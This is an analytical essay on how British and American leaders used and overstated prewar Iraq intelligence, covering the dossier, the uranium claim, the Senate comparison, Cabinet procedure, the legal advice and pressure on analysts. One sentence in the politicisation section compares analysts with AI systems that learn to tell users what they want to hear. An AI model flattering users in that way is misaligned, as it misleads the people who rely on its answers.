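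Blair has a partial defence, because he showed the intelligence chiefs his sentence and they let it through. But he could see for himself that "judged" and "beyond doubt" mean different things.

The duty is also hard to perform. The people best placed to object were experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff, who did not sit on the JIC. They had questioned the certainty of some of the dossier's judgements, and two of them put their reservations in minutes on 19 and 20 September, but the inquiry found no evidence that JIC members from other organisations knew of these minutes at the time. The JIC's members were senior officials who would have had to tell a prime minister, days before he made his case, that he was overstating it. Still, this was the easiest time to object, because once Blair had spoken, a correction would have meant contradicting him in public.

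American officials were even less able to correct a president after he had spoken. A president can declassify intelligence on his own authority, and the Senate committee worried in 2008 that officials could use this power to release what suited their policy and withhold the rest. Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, his speech to the Senate on the day the report came out, added that anyone who disclosed the withheld details to give a more balanced account risked criminal prosecution. So the American agencies mostly had to correct a speech before it was given, when the White House sent them the draft.

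The intelligence agencies left out some of the doubt themselves. In October 2002 the CIA published a public white paper on Iraq's weapons that was already missing caveats from the NIE, so politicians who quoted it didn't have to remove them. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the white paper with the declassified parts of the NIE and found that some of the differences made the agencies look much more confident and more united than they were.

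### Forty-five minutes

The claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes came from an SIS report at the end of August 2002, in which an established source passed on what a senior Iraqi officer had said. In its assessment of 9 September, the JIC wrote that chemical and biological munitions could be with military units and ready for firing within 20 to 45 minutes. Intelligence officials took this to mean battlefield munitions, such as mortar shells, but the JIC did not say so.

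The dossier didn't say which kind of weapon the 45-minute claim referred to. The claim appeared in it four times, including once in the foreword, and Blair repeated it in the Commons. The next day, some newspapers reported that British bases in Cyprus were 45 minutes from attack. Blair later told Parliament that he still hadn't known which kind of weapon was meant when MPs voted for war in March 2003. SIS withdrew the intelligence report behind the claim in 2004.

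The 45-minute claim is a rather poor example of a government exaggerating intelligence, though people often cite it as the clearest one. The analysts had never written down the caveat that mattered, so Blair did not remove it. Lord Butler's committee criticised the Joint Intelligence Committee for using the 45-minute report, in its assessment and in the dossier, without stating what it was believed to refer to.

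Leaders spoke of "weapons of mass destruction", a phrase that covers both a mortar shell of mustard gas and a nuclear missile. The Iraq Inquiry found that ministers tended not to explain whether they meant battlefield or strategic weapons, or whether Iraq might use them as a last resort against an invading army or to terrorise civilians abroad. It thought this had probably made Iraq look more threatening than the detailed JIC assessments supported. The 45-minute claim would have been much less useful to a minister who had asked which weapons it referred to.

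### Uranium from Africa

In his State of the Union address, Bush told Congress that the British government "has learned" that Saddam had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) traces the claim from its origin. Prados, a fellow of the National Security Archive, is a severe critic of the administration, but most of the steps he describes come from official inquiries and released documents.

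The first American reports about Iraq and uranium from Niger relied on information from Italian military intelligence. The CIA circulated it in early February 2002, and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency issued its own report on February 12. The next day, Vice President Cheney asked his CIA briefer about the uranium. The CIA's weapons analysts replied that the claim came from a single foreign source and lacked crucial detail.

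The CIA then sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador, to Niger. He arrived on 26 February and came back in early March convinced that the story was unfounded. Two CIA officers debriefed him on 5 March, and the agency circulated a report three days later, with a comment that the officials he had met "may have intended to influence as well as inform". Nobody gave the report to Cheney, although he had just asked about Niger again. Tenet later explained that it had produced "no solid answers" and so there was no urgency. Prados thinks that Wilson's findings were quite solid and that the agency did not want to confront the vice president with them. French intelligence, the American ambassador in Niger and a senior American officer also looked into the story, and their reports undermined it.

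The uranium claim nevertheless went into the NIE in October, with a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau. That month the CIA had it removed from a speech Bush was to give in Cincinnati. The CIA had also objected when the British put the claim in their dossier. But senior CIA officials mentioned the uranium in testimony to Congress at about this time, and in December the agency let it appear in a government fact sheet. Prados describes the CIA's opposition to the line in the State of the Union as "tepid", whereas the WMD Commission found no request to remove it.

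Bush's sentence accurately reported what the British government had said. Lord Butler's committee later defended the British claim itself as well-founded, because the government had other intelligence and had not relied on the forged Niger documents. So it would be wrong to say that Bush made up the uranium claim.

The president relied on Britain's confidence on a question that divided his own agencies. People can only learn what is true, so the words "has learned" implied that the British were right. He didn't tell the audience that the CIA had kept a similar line out of an address three months earlier. The White House knew of that objection because it had acted on it. The CIA still deserves a good share of the blame. It did not give the president a clear warning, because it objected to the claim in October, permitted it in December and barely resisted it in January.

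### The Senate committee's comparison

Chilcot examined one foreword closely. The Senate committee's *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials* (2008) is much broader and compares speeches with intelligence.

The five main speeches were Cheney's to the Veterans of Foreign Wars in August 2002, Bush's to the United Nations in September, his Cincinnati speech in October, his State of the Union address in January 2003, and Powell's to the Security Council that February. The other statements came from senior officials between the summer of 2002 and March 2003. The committee sorted the claims into eight subjects and, according to Crail, reached 16 conclusions.

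The findings in the table below draw on Crail and two compilations that quote the report's conclusions. *Did We Get Lied Into War?* (Behreandt, 2008) is from a conservative magazine. *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth* (2008) is from the Senate Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal. Where the two compilations quote the same conclusions on al-Qaida, the wording agrees.

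| Officials' claim | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Iraq had chemical weapons | Substantiated |
| Iraq was making chemical weapons (claims before the NIE) | Did not reflect the agencies' uncertainty about whether production was going on |
| Iraq had biological weapons, could produce them and had mobile laboratories | Substantiated |
| Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme | Generally substantiated, but did not convey "substantial disagreements" among the agencies |
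| Iraq had deeply buried weapons facilities that air strikes could not destroy | Not substantiated |
| Iraq had contacts with al-Qaida | Substantiated, but officials left the impression that the contacts had led to real co-operation |
| Iraq and al-Qaida had a partnership, or Iraq had given al-Qaida weapons training | Not substantiated |
| Saddam was prepared to give terrorists such weapons for attacks on the United States | Contradicted by the available intelligence |
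| How things would go in Iraq after an invasion | Did not reflect the concerns and uncertainties in the intelligence |

On germ weapons, the leaders did not claim more than the assessments said. Bush said in January 2003 that "we know" about the mobile laboratories from three Iraqi defectors. This was Curveball's story, and it was false, but the analysts had been just as definite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Key Judgments* (2002), a copy of the NIE's summary, states without qualification that "Baghdad has mobile facilities" for producing biological agents.

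In the row on chemical production, the committee's criticism covers only what Bush and Cheney said before the NIE. In October the agencies told them, with little new evidence, that Iraq had resumed production. A claim that went beyond the intelligence in September therefore matched it a few weeks later, because the assessment had changed and not because the White House had become more cautious. Whether the White House influenced that change is a separate question, but the example shows that whether a statement counts as "substantiated" can depend as much on when it was made as on whether it was honest.

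The leaders left out important dissent about nuclear weapons. Cheney said in his August 2002 speech that "we now know" Saddam had resumed his efforts to acquire them. The State Department's intelligence bureau was already challenging this assumption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*. Cheney cited the first-hand testimony of defectors, including Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel (reproduced in Mukhopadhyay 2003, a compilation of the administration's statements). Kamel had defected in 1995 and was murdered in 1996, so he could not have known what Iraq did after the inspectors left in 1998.

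Iraq was trying to import high-strength aluminium tubes, and the agencies disagreed about whether it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. Analysts at the Department of Energy thought it probably did not. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". On the same day Cheney said he knew "with absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying the equipment it needed to enrich uranium. This is a clearer example than the uranium claim or the 45-minute claim, because the officials expressed certainty about a question that divided the agencies.

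The case against the leaders is strongest on terrorism. Bush said in Cincinnati that "we've learned" that Iraq had trained al-Qaida members in bomb-making, poisons and gases. NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite* reports that Rice had said a month earlier that the information came from captured al-Qaida members, and that Bush did not mention this. The claim about chemical and biological training depended on one source, whom the agencies soon discredited. Cheney repeatedly raised a supposed meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The agencies never confirmed the meeting.

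Bush also warned in Cincinnati that Saddam could secretly give one of his weapons to terrorists "without fingerprints". This was the only claim the committee found contradicted, and it was central because it explained why a weak country thousands of miles away threatened Americans. The NIE said Saddam might take the extreme step of helping al-Qaida attack the United States if he was desperate enough. An invasion was the most likely cause of such desperation. The Iraq Inquiry records that the JIC had also judged co-operation between Iraq and al-Qaida "unlikely", and saw no "credible evidence" that Iraq had passed weapons technology to terrorists.

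Cheney predicted on 16 March 2003 that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. Nearly a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned of serious resistance from Baathists, jihadists and Arab nationalists. The committee acknowledged that the agencies had written little about the aftermath of an invasion before January 2003, that senior policymakers had not asked for more, and that officials may have had other sources it did not explore.

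### The Republican replies

The committee voted ten to five in April 2008, with two Republicans, Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe, joining the Democrats. In additional views quoted by Media Matters (2008), they endorsed the two final reports, despite some misgivings, as "the final chapter" of the inquiry. Four of the five opponents, led by Christopher Bond, signed a minority view.

Their first reply was that Democrats had said the same things. They attached statements by Democratic members of Congress and former vice president Al Gore about Iraq's weapons and its ties to terrorists. The Washington Examiner's *Jay Rockefeller's Amnesia* quotes Rockefeller himself telling the Senate in October 2002 that there was "unmistakable evidence" that Saddam was working aggressively on nuclear weapons. As a member of the intelligence committee, Rockefeller already had access to the classified NIE, including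 its dissents.

Rockefeller answered in 2008 that Congress was not pushing for the invasion, and that its members lacked the executive's access to intelligence because they did not see raw reports or the President's Daily Brief. He also complained that they had received the NIE only three days before the Senate was expected to vote. His first point is fair, since people give a president's word about a foreign threat far more weight than a senator's. His complaints about access and timing are weaker. The CIA delivered the NIE on the evening of 1 October, according to NNBW, and the Senate voted on the 11th. The articles in the daily brief also had more alarming headlines and fewer caveats than the NIE, so a senator who read the whole estimate was in some ways better warned about the uncertainty than a president who relied on the brief.

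The Republican reply proves less than its supporters wanted, because if a senator and a vice president both present a disputed judgement as certain, both have overstated it. Bond practically conceded this before the 2006 elections, when he allowed in *Bond Statement on Continuing Democratic Efforts to Politicize Intelligence* that statements "on both sides of the aisle may have gone too far" in treating the intelligence as definitive. The reply does weaken the claim that the administration was uniquely dishonest. It also suggests that politicians who read the NIE could end up about as certain as the administration, which supports the complaint that the analysts had buried their doubts.

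The second reply was that officials had repeated what the agencies told them and that the agencies were wrong. This is correct for the basic claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the Democratic majority accepted the reply on that point. Rockefeller told the Senate that many of the administration's statements matched the underlying intelligence. This was a large concession, because the public case for war centred on Iraq's possession of these weapons.

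Faulty intelligence cannot explain the rest of the table, where officials made a claim that the intelligence contradicted and left out the Energy Department's view of the tubes. On both matters, some or all of the agencies had been closer to the truth than the officials they supposedly misled. Prados also objects that a match between speech and intelligence means little if the agencies had censored themselves to please the White House. If he is right, even the "substantiated" rows are a weaker defence than they appear, but the committee's comparison could not settle whether the agencies had done so.

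The minority had a better case when it complained about procedure. Common Dreams' *Senate Finds Pre-War Bush Claims Exaggerated, False* (2008) quotes the dissenters' charge that they had been "entirely cut out of the process". The officials whose words the committee judged had no chance to respond. The majority also refused to review statements from the Clinton administration, even though the whole committee had agreed in 2004 to cover statements by government officials from the Gulf War period onwards. Rockefeller argued that earlier statements, and those of junior officials, were less central to the decision for war. That was a reasonable choice of priorities, but it made the inquiry narrower than the one both parties had agreed to.

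Testimony from the officials would have mattered most for the question of motive. Rockefeller told the Senate that where the intelligence did not support a statement, the committee "renders no judgment as to why". Cheney may have known that he was exaggerating, or he may have been so sure of Saddam's guilt that the dissents seemed minor. Comparing the texts cannot show which. Yet on the day the report came out, Rockefeller also announced that the administration had led the nation into war "under false pretenses", and he left out most of the report's many caveats.

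## The view that the failure was collective, and who bore the consequences

When Lord Butler presented his report in July 2004, a journalist asked him who was to blame. "I think there is no single individual to blame," he replied. He called it "a collective operation" in which there had been failures, but no deliberate intent by the government to mislead. Barder (2004), a retired diplomat and critic of the war, summed up the outcome as "All were to blame, and none shall be blamed" when he quoted Butler's answer two days later in *What the Butler Committee Saw*.

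Butler had a reasonable case for calling the failure collective. His committee had criticised SIS for the way it checked its sources, the JIC for leaving the limits of the intelligence out of the dossier, and Blair's circle for the way it made decisions. None of them could have produced the whole failure alone. Butler had also said at the outset that he would examine institutions and processes, not individuals.

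The government held in an official paper of May 2004 that the main aim of an inquiry was to "learn lessons, not apportion blame", as Quinlan reports in *Lessons for Governmental Process* (2004). Quinlan, a former head of the Ministry of Defence's civil service, adds the practical reason that the more an inquiry concentrates on blame, the more it needs careful legal procedure, which takes time and money. Sir Richard Scott's inquiry into the supply of military equipment to Iraq, which some commentators thought needlessly adversarial, took nearly four years in the 1990s. Butler's committee finished in just over five months, after 36 meetings and 47 witnesses, according to its report, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004).

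But "collective" also has a stricter meaning in British government, which Butler, a former Cabinet Secretary, knew well. By convention the Cabinet takes collective responsibility for the government's most important decisions, so every minister who stays in it answers for them, which is almost the opposite of having nobody to blame. Holding ministers to this is fair only if they had a real chance to consider the decision, and Butler and Chilcot both doubted that they had.

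### How the Cabinet considered Iraq

The full Cabinet is too large to work through a difficult policy in detail, so committees of ministers test the options first. The committee for defence and overseas policy held its last prewar meeting on Iraq in March 1999, four years before the invasion. The Iraq Inquiry found that Blair made most of the later decisions with one minister at a time, or in meetings with Foreign Secretary Jack Straw, Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon and a few officials. Officials took minutes at only some of these meetings.

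Blair's government could work more formally when it wanted to. Between September 2001 and January 2002, ministers held 46 meetings on terrorism and the campaign in Afghanistan. But informality was common in Downing Street. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, told Lord Hutton's inquiry that officials took minutes at three of the roughly 17 meetings held there each day. This struck Peter Hennessy, a historian who had studied British government for decades (Hennessy (2004), in *The Lightning Flash on the Road to Baghdad*).

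Butler objected that most ministers learned about Iraq from oral briefings by Blair, Straw and Hoon. Officials wrote papers of "excellent quality", but neither the Cabinet nor a Cabinet committee discussed them. Ministers who receive a paper a few days ahead can ask their own departments or the intelligence agencies what is wrong with it, while those who first hear the argument in the meeting can raise only the objections that occur to them there. Butler thought the practice reduced "the scope for informed collective political judgement", and that this was especially risky when hard facts were so difficult to obtain.

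The Iraq Inquiry, which had more of the records, saw the minutes of 26 Cabinet meetings between 28 February 2002 and 17 March 2003 at which Iraq came up. Only five included a substantive discussion of the policy, and none of those five took place between 23 September 2002 and 16 January 2003. Blair had promised the Cabinet a discussion of the military options, but it did not discuss them substantively before 17 March, the day it agreed to the war.

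The inquiry also listed eleven points at which a group of ministers should have discussed the policy on the basis of agreed advice from officials. They included the decisions to offer the Americans ground troops for planning purposes in October 2002 and to send a large force to southern Iraq in January 2003. Another was what Blair should tell Bush at Camp David in September 2002. Blair had written to Bush on 28 July, "I will be with you, whatever." The note set out the British position at length, and only officials in Downing Street saw it before he sent it. Straw received a copy afterwards, but Hoon, who would have to provide the soldiers, did not.

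Blair disputed that he had kept the Cabinet uninformed. He told the inquiry that the Cabinet had discussed Iraq "again and again and again", and that the options were simple: effective sanctions, inspections that worked, or removing Saddam. Lord Turnbull, the Cabinet Secretary at the time, denied that Blair's small group on Iraq was "sofa government" by Blair and his political cronies. He said it was a professional forum with the right people in it, except possibly Clare Short, the international development secretary, who was left out. An insider told Hennessy in April 2003 that Blair's morning meeting on Iraq, with its fixed membership and prepared papers, was "pretty damn close" to a Cabinet committee.

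These are good answers to the charge that amateurs ran the policy. They don't address the lack of challenge, because people who carry out a policy every day are badly placed to ask whether it is a mistake. The Iraq Inquiry suggested that the chancellor, the deputy prime minister or Robin Cook could have provided some challenge. Cook was a former foreign secretary with known doubts about the policy.

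Better procedure would probably not have corrected the intelligence, because a Cabinet committee would have received the same JIC assessments as Blair and had no better means of checking them. The committee might have helped more with questions that politicians are equipped to ask, such as whether the war was lawful, what would follow it, and why it had to start in March.

The other ministers share some of the fault. Hennessy compares them with the Cabinet of October 1956, before the Suez war. Anthony Eden, the prime minister, told his Cabinet of "secret conversations" in Paris with Israeli representatives, from which it appeared that Israel would not launch a full-scale attack on Egypt alone. His colleagues could have guessed what was going on, but did not press him. The ministers of 2003 could have demanded papers, or refused to agree without them. Cook resigned on the eve of the war. Most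 of the others accepted a procedure that made it hard to object, and then accepted the decision.

### The letters of March 2003

The clearest example of misplaced responsibility is the legal case for war. Lord Goldsmith, who as Attorney General was the government's chief legal adviser, had warned ministers that they could not justify an attack as self-defence, because Iraq posed no imminent threat. The legal basis therefore had to come from the United Nations.

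Britain's legal case for war relied on resolution 678, in which the Security Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990. The fighting had ended in a ceasefire with conditions. If Iraq failed to take the final opportunity that resolution 1441 had given it, the argument went, the basis of the ceasefire was gone and the old authority to use force revived, so Britain would not need another vote.

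For months, Downing Street did not want a formal opinion on this. The instructions Goldsmith received on 9 December told him not to reply immediately. He gave Blair a draft on 14 January 2003 and further advice on 30 January, but neither went to Straw or Hoon at the time. Blair and Powell had asked him to keep his views from other ministers unless Downing Street agreed. He attended Cabinet on 16 January, but nobody discussed his views.

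In his formal advice of 7 March, Goldsmith said that a "reasonable case" could be made for revival without a further resolution, but that a court might well disagree and a second resolution was the safest course. He said the argument would hold only if there were "strong factual grounds" for concluding that Iraq had failed to take its last chance. The government would need hard evidence, and the UN inspectors' views would be highly significant. He told Blair to consider extremely carefully, in the light of the inspectors' latest reports, whether the evidence was good enough.

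The head of the armed forces and the government's senior civil service lawyer wanted a clearer answer, since their people would have to carry out the policy. On 13 March Goldsmith concluded that, on the "better view", the war would be lawful without another resolution, but the question of fact remained open.

The next day Goldsmith's office wrote to Downing Street that strong evidence of Iraq's failure to comply was an essential part of the legal basis, but that whether Iraq had committed further breaches was "a judgement for the Prime Minister". Goldsmith understood that Blair had no doubt that it had, and asked for confirmation. On 15 March Blair's private secretary confirmed that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view". As his reasons, he repeated the resolution's description of a breach as false statements or omissions in Iraq's declarations and a failure to co-operate fully.

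Neither letter mentioned the inspectors, whose views Goldsmith had called highly significant a week earlier. Blair neither sought nor received advice on the evidence before he replied. The Iraq Inquiry called the reply "perfunctory" and could not establish what specific grounds Blair had relied on.

On 17 March Goldsmith told the Cabinet it was "plain" that Iraq had failed to comply and that the authority to use force had revived. He had passed the judgement about Iraq's conduct to Blair, and ministers now heard it with the lawyer's authority behind it. The Cabinet did not see the letters or the advice of 7 March, which gave arguments on both sides, and was not told how Blair had reached his view. Straw, Hoon and John Reid, the Labour Party chairman, had read that advice, but none of them asked why Goldsmith's view had changed. Most of the Cabinet members who gave evidence to the inquiry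 thought Goldsmith's job that day was simply to tell them whether there was a legal basis for war.

Goldsmith relied on Blair for the facts, and Blair relied on him for the law. The Cabinet relied on both without seeing how much they depended on each other.

Dividing the question this way was not improper. A lawyer has no special knowledge of whether a country is hiding weapons, and a prime minister can reasonably be expected to decide that. The inquiry rejected Short's suggestion that the letters were a "side deal", and concluded that the Cabinet had not been misled. But it complained that nobody had done the work of examining whether Iraq was in breach. It said senior ministers should have considered that question together, on formal advice, and reported to the Cabinet, which should have known about the legal uncertainties before it agreed to a war.

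The letters do establish responsibility in one respect, since they record that the judgement was Blair's. But they don't record its basis, so there is almost no way to test it later.

### The problem of many hands

Political theorists call the general difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, each can often say truthfully that his part was small, that he relied on someone else's work, or that the result would have been the same without him. If we accept all these excuses, a group can cause a disaster for which no one seems answerable.

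Brian Jones, who ran the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that dealt with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, was one of the two experts who put their doubts about the September dossier in writing. He returned from leave on 18 September 2002, six days before publication, and found his staff worried that the draft was too certain. Jones thought Iraq had probably continued to make chemical agents, but he had seen no intelligence that showed it, and he said so in a memo to his managers on the 19th. On the same day his chief, Air Marshal Joe French, agreed to the text at the Joint Intelligence Committee.

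SIS had issued a further intelligence report on 11 September that Jones's experts had not been allowed to see. Senior managers in SIS and the Defence Intelligence Staff, rather than the experts, had judged its significance. Jones regarded his written dissent as an unusual step, but the Chief of Defence Intelligence told the Committee of Privy Counsellors that he saw it as "part of the day-to-day process".

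The best reply to the problem of many hands is that each person can still be judged by what he knew, what he did, and what he could have done instead. Jones acted well by this standard, since he objected in writing before publication. His managers did worse, because they could have shown the secret report to somebody qualified to assess it. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), the official response to Butler, records that Butler's committee thought they should have, and the government accepted the point. The committee therefore criticised particular people's conduct, even though its conclusion identifies them only as senior managers.

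The number of people involved in a failure does not have to reduce anyone's share of the blame. If two guards fall asleep on the same night, neither one's guilt is halved. A person may be less at fault if he had no way of knowing or no power to act, and a junior analyst has a much stronger claim to that excuse than a member of the JIC. Barder reports that a former member of the committee asked why none of the several members who outranked its chairman, John Scarlett, stepped in when he worked so closely with Blair's staff on the dossier.

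Butler didn't quite keep to his own rule about individuals. His report recommended that Scarlett take up his new appointment as head of SIS, although it had criticised the dossier he was responsible for. The committee may have wanted to stop readers from taking criticism of the JIC as a verdict on Scarlett, its chairman. But if it knew enough about his conduct to support his appointment, it is hard to see why it could not have assessed the conduct of others.

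The wording may also have been a compromise. The Independent reported that Lord Inge, one of the committee's five members, acknowledged splits over the report's language, though he had agreed to its conclusions. Quinlan thought it would be surprising if the members had not bargained. He also thought it an achievement that five people with such different backgrounds had produced a unanimous report that was still uncomfortable for the government.

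Butler's view that the failure was collective is accurate about the intelligence. Different people were responsible for the sources, the validation, the assessments and the drafting, all of which went wrong, and most of them seem to have believed what they wrote. Blaming one person would have been unfair and would have made it easier for everyone else to carry on as before.

The view that the failure was collective is much less accurate about the decision to go to war. Quinlan thinks the prime minister's personal choice drove British participation to a degree unmatched since Eden and Suez. Butler's own criticism of the Cabinet supports this, because decisions made by a small group, without papers for the rest of the Cabinet, are not very collective. Blair alone signed the foreword to the dossier, and by the government's own account the view that Iraq was in breach was his.

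Butler's finding was true but evasive. Asked who was to blame, he answered a narrower question by finding that no one person was to blame for everything. That leaves room for a fairly long list of people who were each to blame for something, and his committee had collected much of the evidence for such a list.

### Resignations, promotions and elections

The most prominent people in Britain to lose their jobs over the dossier worked for the BBC. In May 2003 its reporter Andrew Gilligan broadcast a claim that the government had exaggerated the intelligence. David Kelly, the government weapons expert who was his source, killed himself that July after his name became public. On 18 July the government appointed Lord Hutton to investigate, and he reported on 28 January 2004 (Iraq Inquiry, *Iraq's weapons of mass destruction*, 2016).

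Hennessy writes that Hutton worked as judges do, assessing the charges and then acquitting or convicting. The convictions fell almost entirely on the BBC, whose chairman, Gavyn Davies, and director-general, Greg Dyke, resigned. Barder thought "whitewash" a fair description of Hutton's report, and complained that the two men had lost their jobs over a single early-morning radio item that contained one inaccuracy but was basically right. That is too generous to Gilligan, who had alleged that the government probably knew the 45-minute claim was wrong. No inquiry found that it did. Still, the BBC's leaders lost their jobs over an overstated and weakly supported claim, while the government's leaders did not lose theirs for doing much the same on a far more serious matter.

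The consequences for dissenters varied. The police arrested Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, after she revealed an American email about eavesdropping at the United Nations. According to Aldrich, the authorities quickly dropped the case when her lawyers seemed likely to ask about Goldsmith's advice. About half a dozen SIS officers who were unhappy about Iraq and the public use of intelligence decided to leave the service. None spoke publicly, and some moved to other posts in Whitehall.

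The government chose Scarlett as the next head of SIS while Butler's committee was still at work, which Quinlan considered too hasty. Scarlett took up the post that summer. In the United States, George Tenet cited family reasons when he resigned as Director of Central Intelligence, shortly before the Senate committee published its first report. In December 2004 President Bush awarded him the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the country's highest civilian honour.

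Blair told Parliament that he accepted personal responsibility for the errors. Barder asked what this could mean if the head of government then carried on as before. An older British practice was for a minister to resign over a failure that occurred on his watch, as Lord Carrington did as foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. A minister can do this without admitting personal wrongdoing, so a collective failure can have a consequence without first settling how much each person was to blame. Nobody in Blair's government resigned in this way after Butler reported.

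The people whose conduct was in question largely decided whether anyone would investigate it. The House of Commons could have forced an inquiry, but the government had a large majority, and in 2003 the House voted three times against an independent one. Hennessy points out that the inquiries that did take place were not voluntary, since Kelly's death led to Hutton's and Butler's followed Bush's decision to set up his own commission. A parliamentary committee later recommended in *Government by Inquiry* that ministers should have to justify decisions about whether to hold an inquiry against published criteria.

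When the Commons debated Butler's report on 20 July 2004, most speakers were severe. Quinlan counted 23 back-bench speeches, twelve of them by Labour members, and found that only three gave Blair unequivocal support. Ministers and the media took little notice. The Conservative leader, Michael Howard, was in a poor position to attack because his party had eagerly supported the war. MPs also did not know that SIS would withdraw a significant part of the intelligence behind the dossier. It did so only in September, after all four British inquiries had reported.

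That left the voters to hold the leaders to account. Bush won re-election in November 2004 against John Kerry, who had voted to authorise the war. Labour won again in May 2005, but with a much smaller majority, probably in part because of Iraq. Elections are a clumsy way to judge a decision like this. A voter who was angry about the dossier but wanted a Labour government could not express both with one vote, and neither country's main opposition offered a leader or party that had consistently opposed the war.

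The last and fullest examination of Blair's conduct was the Iraq Inquiry, which his successor, Gordon Brown, set up in 2009. It reported in July 2016, more than thirteen years after the invasion and nine years after Blair left office. The inquiry had access to Cabinet minutes and Blair's notes to Bush, and its report identified which decisions were his.

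## Whether political demand shaped the assessments

A leader who relied on a bad assessment has an excuse for being wrong, but he loses most of it if he helped make the assessment bad. Critics of both governments think this happened over Iraq, while the official inquiries mostly concluded that it didn't. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "politicisation" covers several kinds of conduct that leave very different evidence.

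In the crudest kind of political influence, an official orders an analyst to change a judgement, or makes clear that the analyst will suffer for refusing. Officials can also keep questioning analysts in one direction, sending unwelcome answers back for another look and accepting welcome ones without comment. Or analysts may anticipate what their readers want and word their papers accordingly without being asked, much as some AI systems learn to tell users what they want to hear.

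An official who can't check an assessment himself has few ways to test it other than repeated questioning, but this creates a bias if he questions only one kind of conclusion. Suppose that analysts who review a false report wrongly accept it one time in ten. If the official sends every rejection back for up to two more reviews, and the reviews are independent, the chance that the report is accepted rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Reviews by the same few people are not independent, so the real figure would differ. The extra reviews also lead analysts to accept some true reports they had wrongly rejected, so the official may honestly believe that he is being thorough, even though nobody rechecks the false reports that were accepted the first time.

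### Whom the inquiries asked

There is strong evidence that officials did not order analysts to reach particular conclusions. In 2004 the Senate committee reported no evidence that officials had tried to "coerce, influence or press" analysts to change their judgements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. No analyst told the committee that political pressure had changed his conclusions about Iraq's weapons or its links to al-Qaida. The committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, said "We found quite the opposite", as quoted by Carafano for the Heritage Foundation.

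The WMD Commission agreed a year later. The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes its finding that the analysts who worked on Iraq's weapons "universally agreed" that political pressure had never led them to alter a judgement. In its slightly more guarded formal conclusion, reproduced in OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005), the commission found that the agencies had not made or changed any judgement in response to political pressure, but that the "pervasive conventional wisdom" about Saddam's weapons had affected the analysis.

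Paul Pillar, formerly the senior American analyst for the Middle East, thought both inquiries had used the wrong test. He complained in an interview that they were basically asking analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and that real politicisation rarely works that way (Truthdig, *CIA Veteran*). He also doubted that analysts would answer candidly, since few would want to admit that politics had affected their own papers (Prados).

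The analysts also had a motive to say the White House had pressured them. By 2004 they were taking most of the blame for one of the worst intelligence failures in American history, and saying they had followed orders would have been a better excuse than saying the mistake was their own. If anyone had given such orders, at least one analyst who received them would probably have said so. Their unanimous denial is therefore good evidence that there were no orders, but much weaker evidence that they weren't influenced in ways they might not have noticed.

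In Britain, the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee was the first to examine the question and had the least access; the government did not let it question the intelligence chiefs. After hearing from Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, it concluded that he had neither exerted nor sought improper influence on the drafting of the September dossier. The committee reasoned in *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) that nobody could credibly establish political meddling without reliable evidence that intelligence staff had complained about the dossier or tried to distance themselves from it. Brian Jones and his chemical weapons expert had put their reservations about the dossier's certainty in writing the previous September. Their minutes did not accuse politicians of anything, but they were the kind of evidence the committee had said was missing.

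By its own account, Lord Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors compared the JIC's assessments with a full list of the intelligence available for them, including reports the agencies had rejected. This method was better because it did not depend on anyone confessing. If officials had distorted the intelligence in the assessments, the comparison should have exposed it. The committee found no deliberate distortion.

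Such a comparison is less useful if demand affected the intelligence itself. A CIA-published article on Britain's spy machinery describes Butler's concern that the SIS section responsible for checking reports faced urgent demands for assessments of Iraq's weapons while operational resources were limited. Under that pressure, a service may accept a weak report that it would otherwise have questioned. The JIC's assessment can then reflect the intelligence accurately and still be partly a product of the government's demand.

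### The questions about al-Qaida

Many American analysts reported pressure, but mostly over possible links between Saddam and Osama bin Laden rather than over weapons. They told the Senate committee that they felt it especially from the Defense Department, and that they repeatedly had to search old reports for links they might have missed. The deputy director of the CIA's terrorism analysis office agreed that the pressure had been "intense", but described it as pressure "to ensure we got this one right" (Los Angeles Times).

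Vice President Cheney was the most persistent questioner. According to Prados, he pressed his CIA briefers hard when other agencies gave him a darker picture than the CIA did, and sent them back even after they had checked and returned with the same answer. He was especially critical of the CIA's refusal to accept the story of the Prague meeting. He also visited CIA headquarters almost a dozen times. According to the Arms Control Association, three Democratic senators objected in an additional view that officials had been "repetitively tasking" analysts to revise their judgements.

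In August 2002, staff of Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy, attended a meeting of analysts who were beginning a broader study of Iraq and terrorism. Feith's staff criticised the CIA for failing to find a link between Iraq and bin Laden, and presented evidence that they said the agency had ignored. Several analysts told the Senate committee that it was unusual to have policy officials in the room. The Democrats called the meeting "clear evidence of the administration politicizing an analytical process". The analysts who attended said it had not changed their conclusions.

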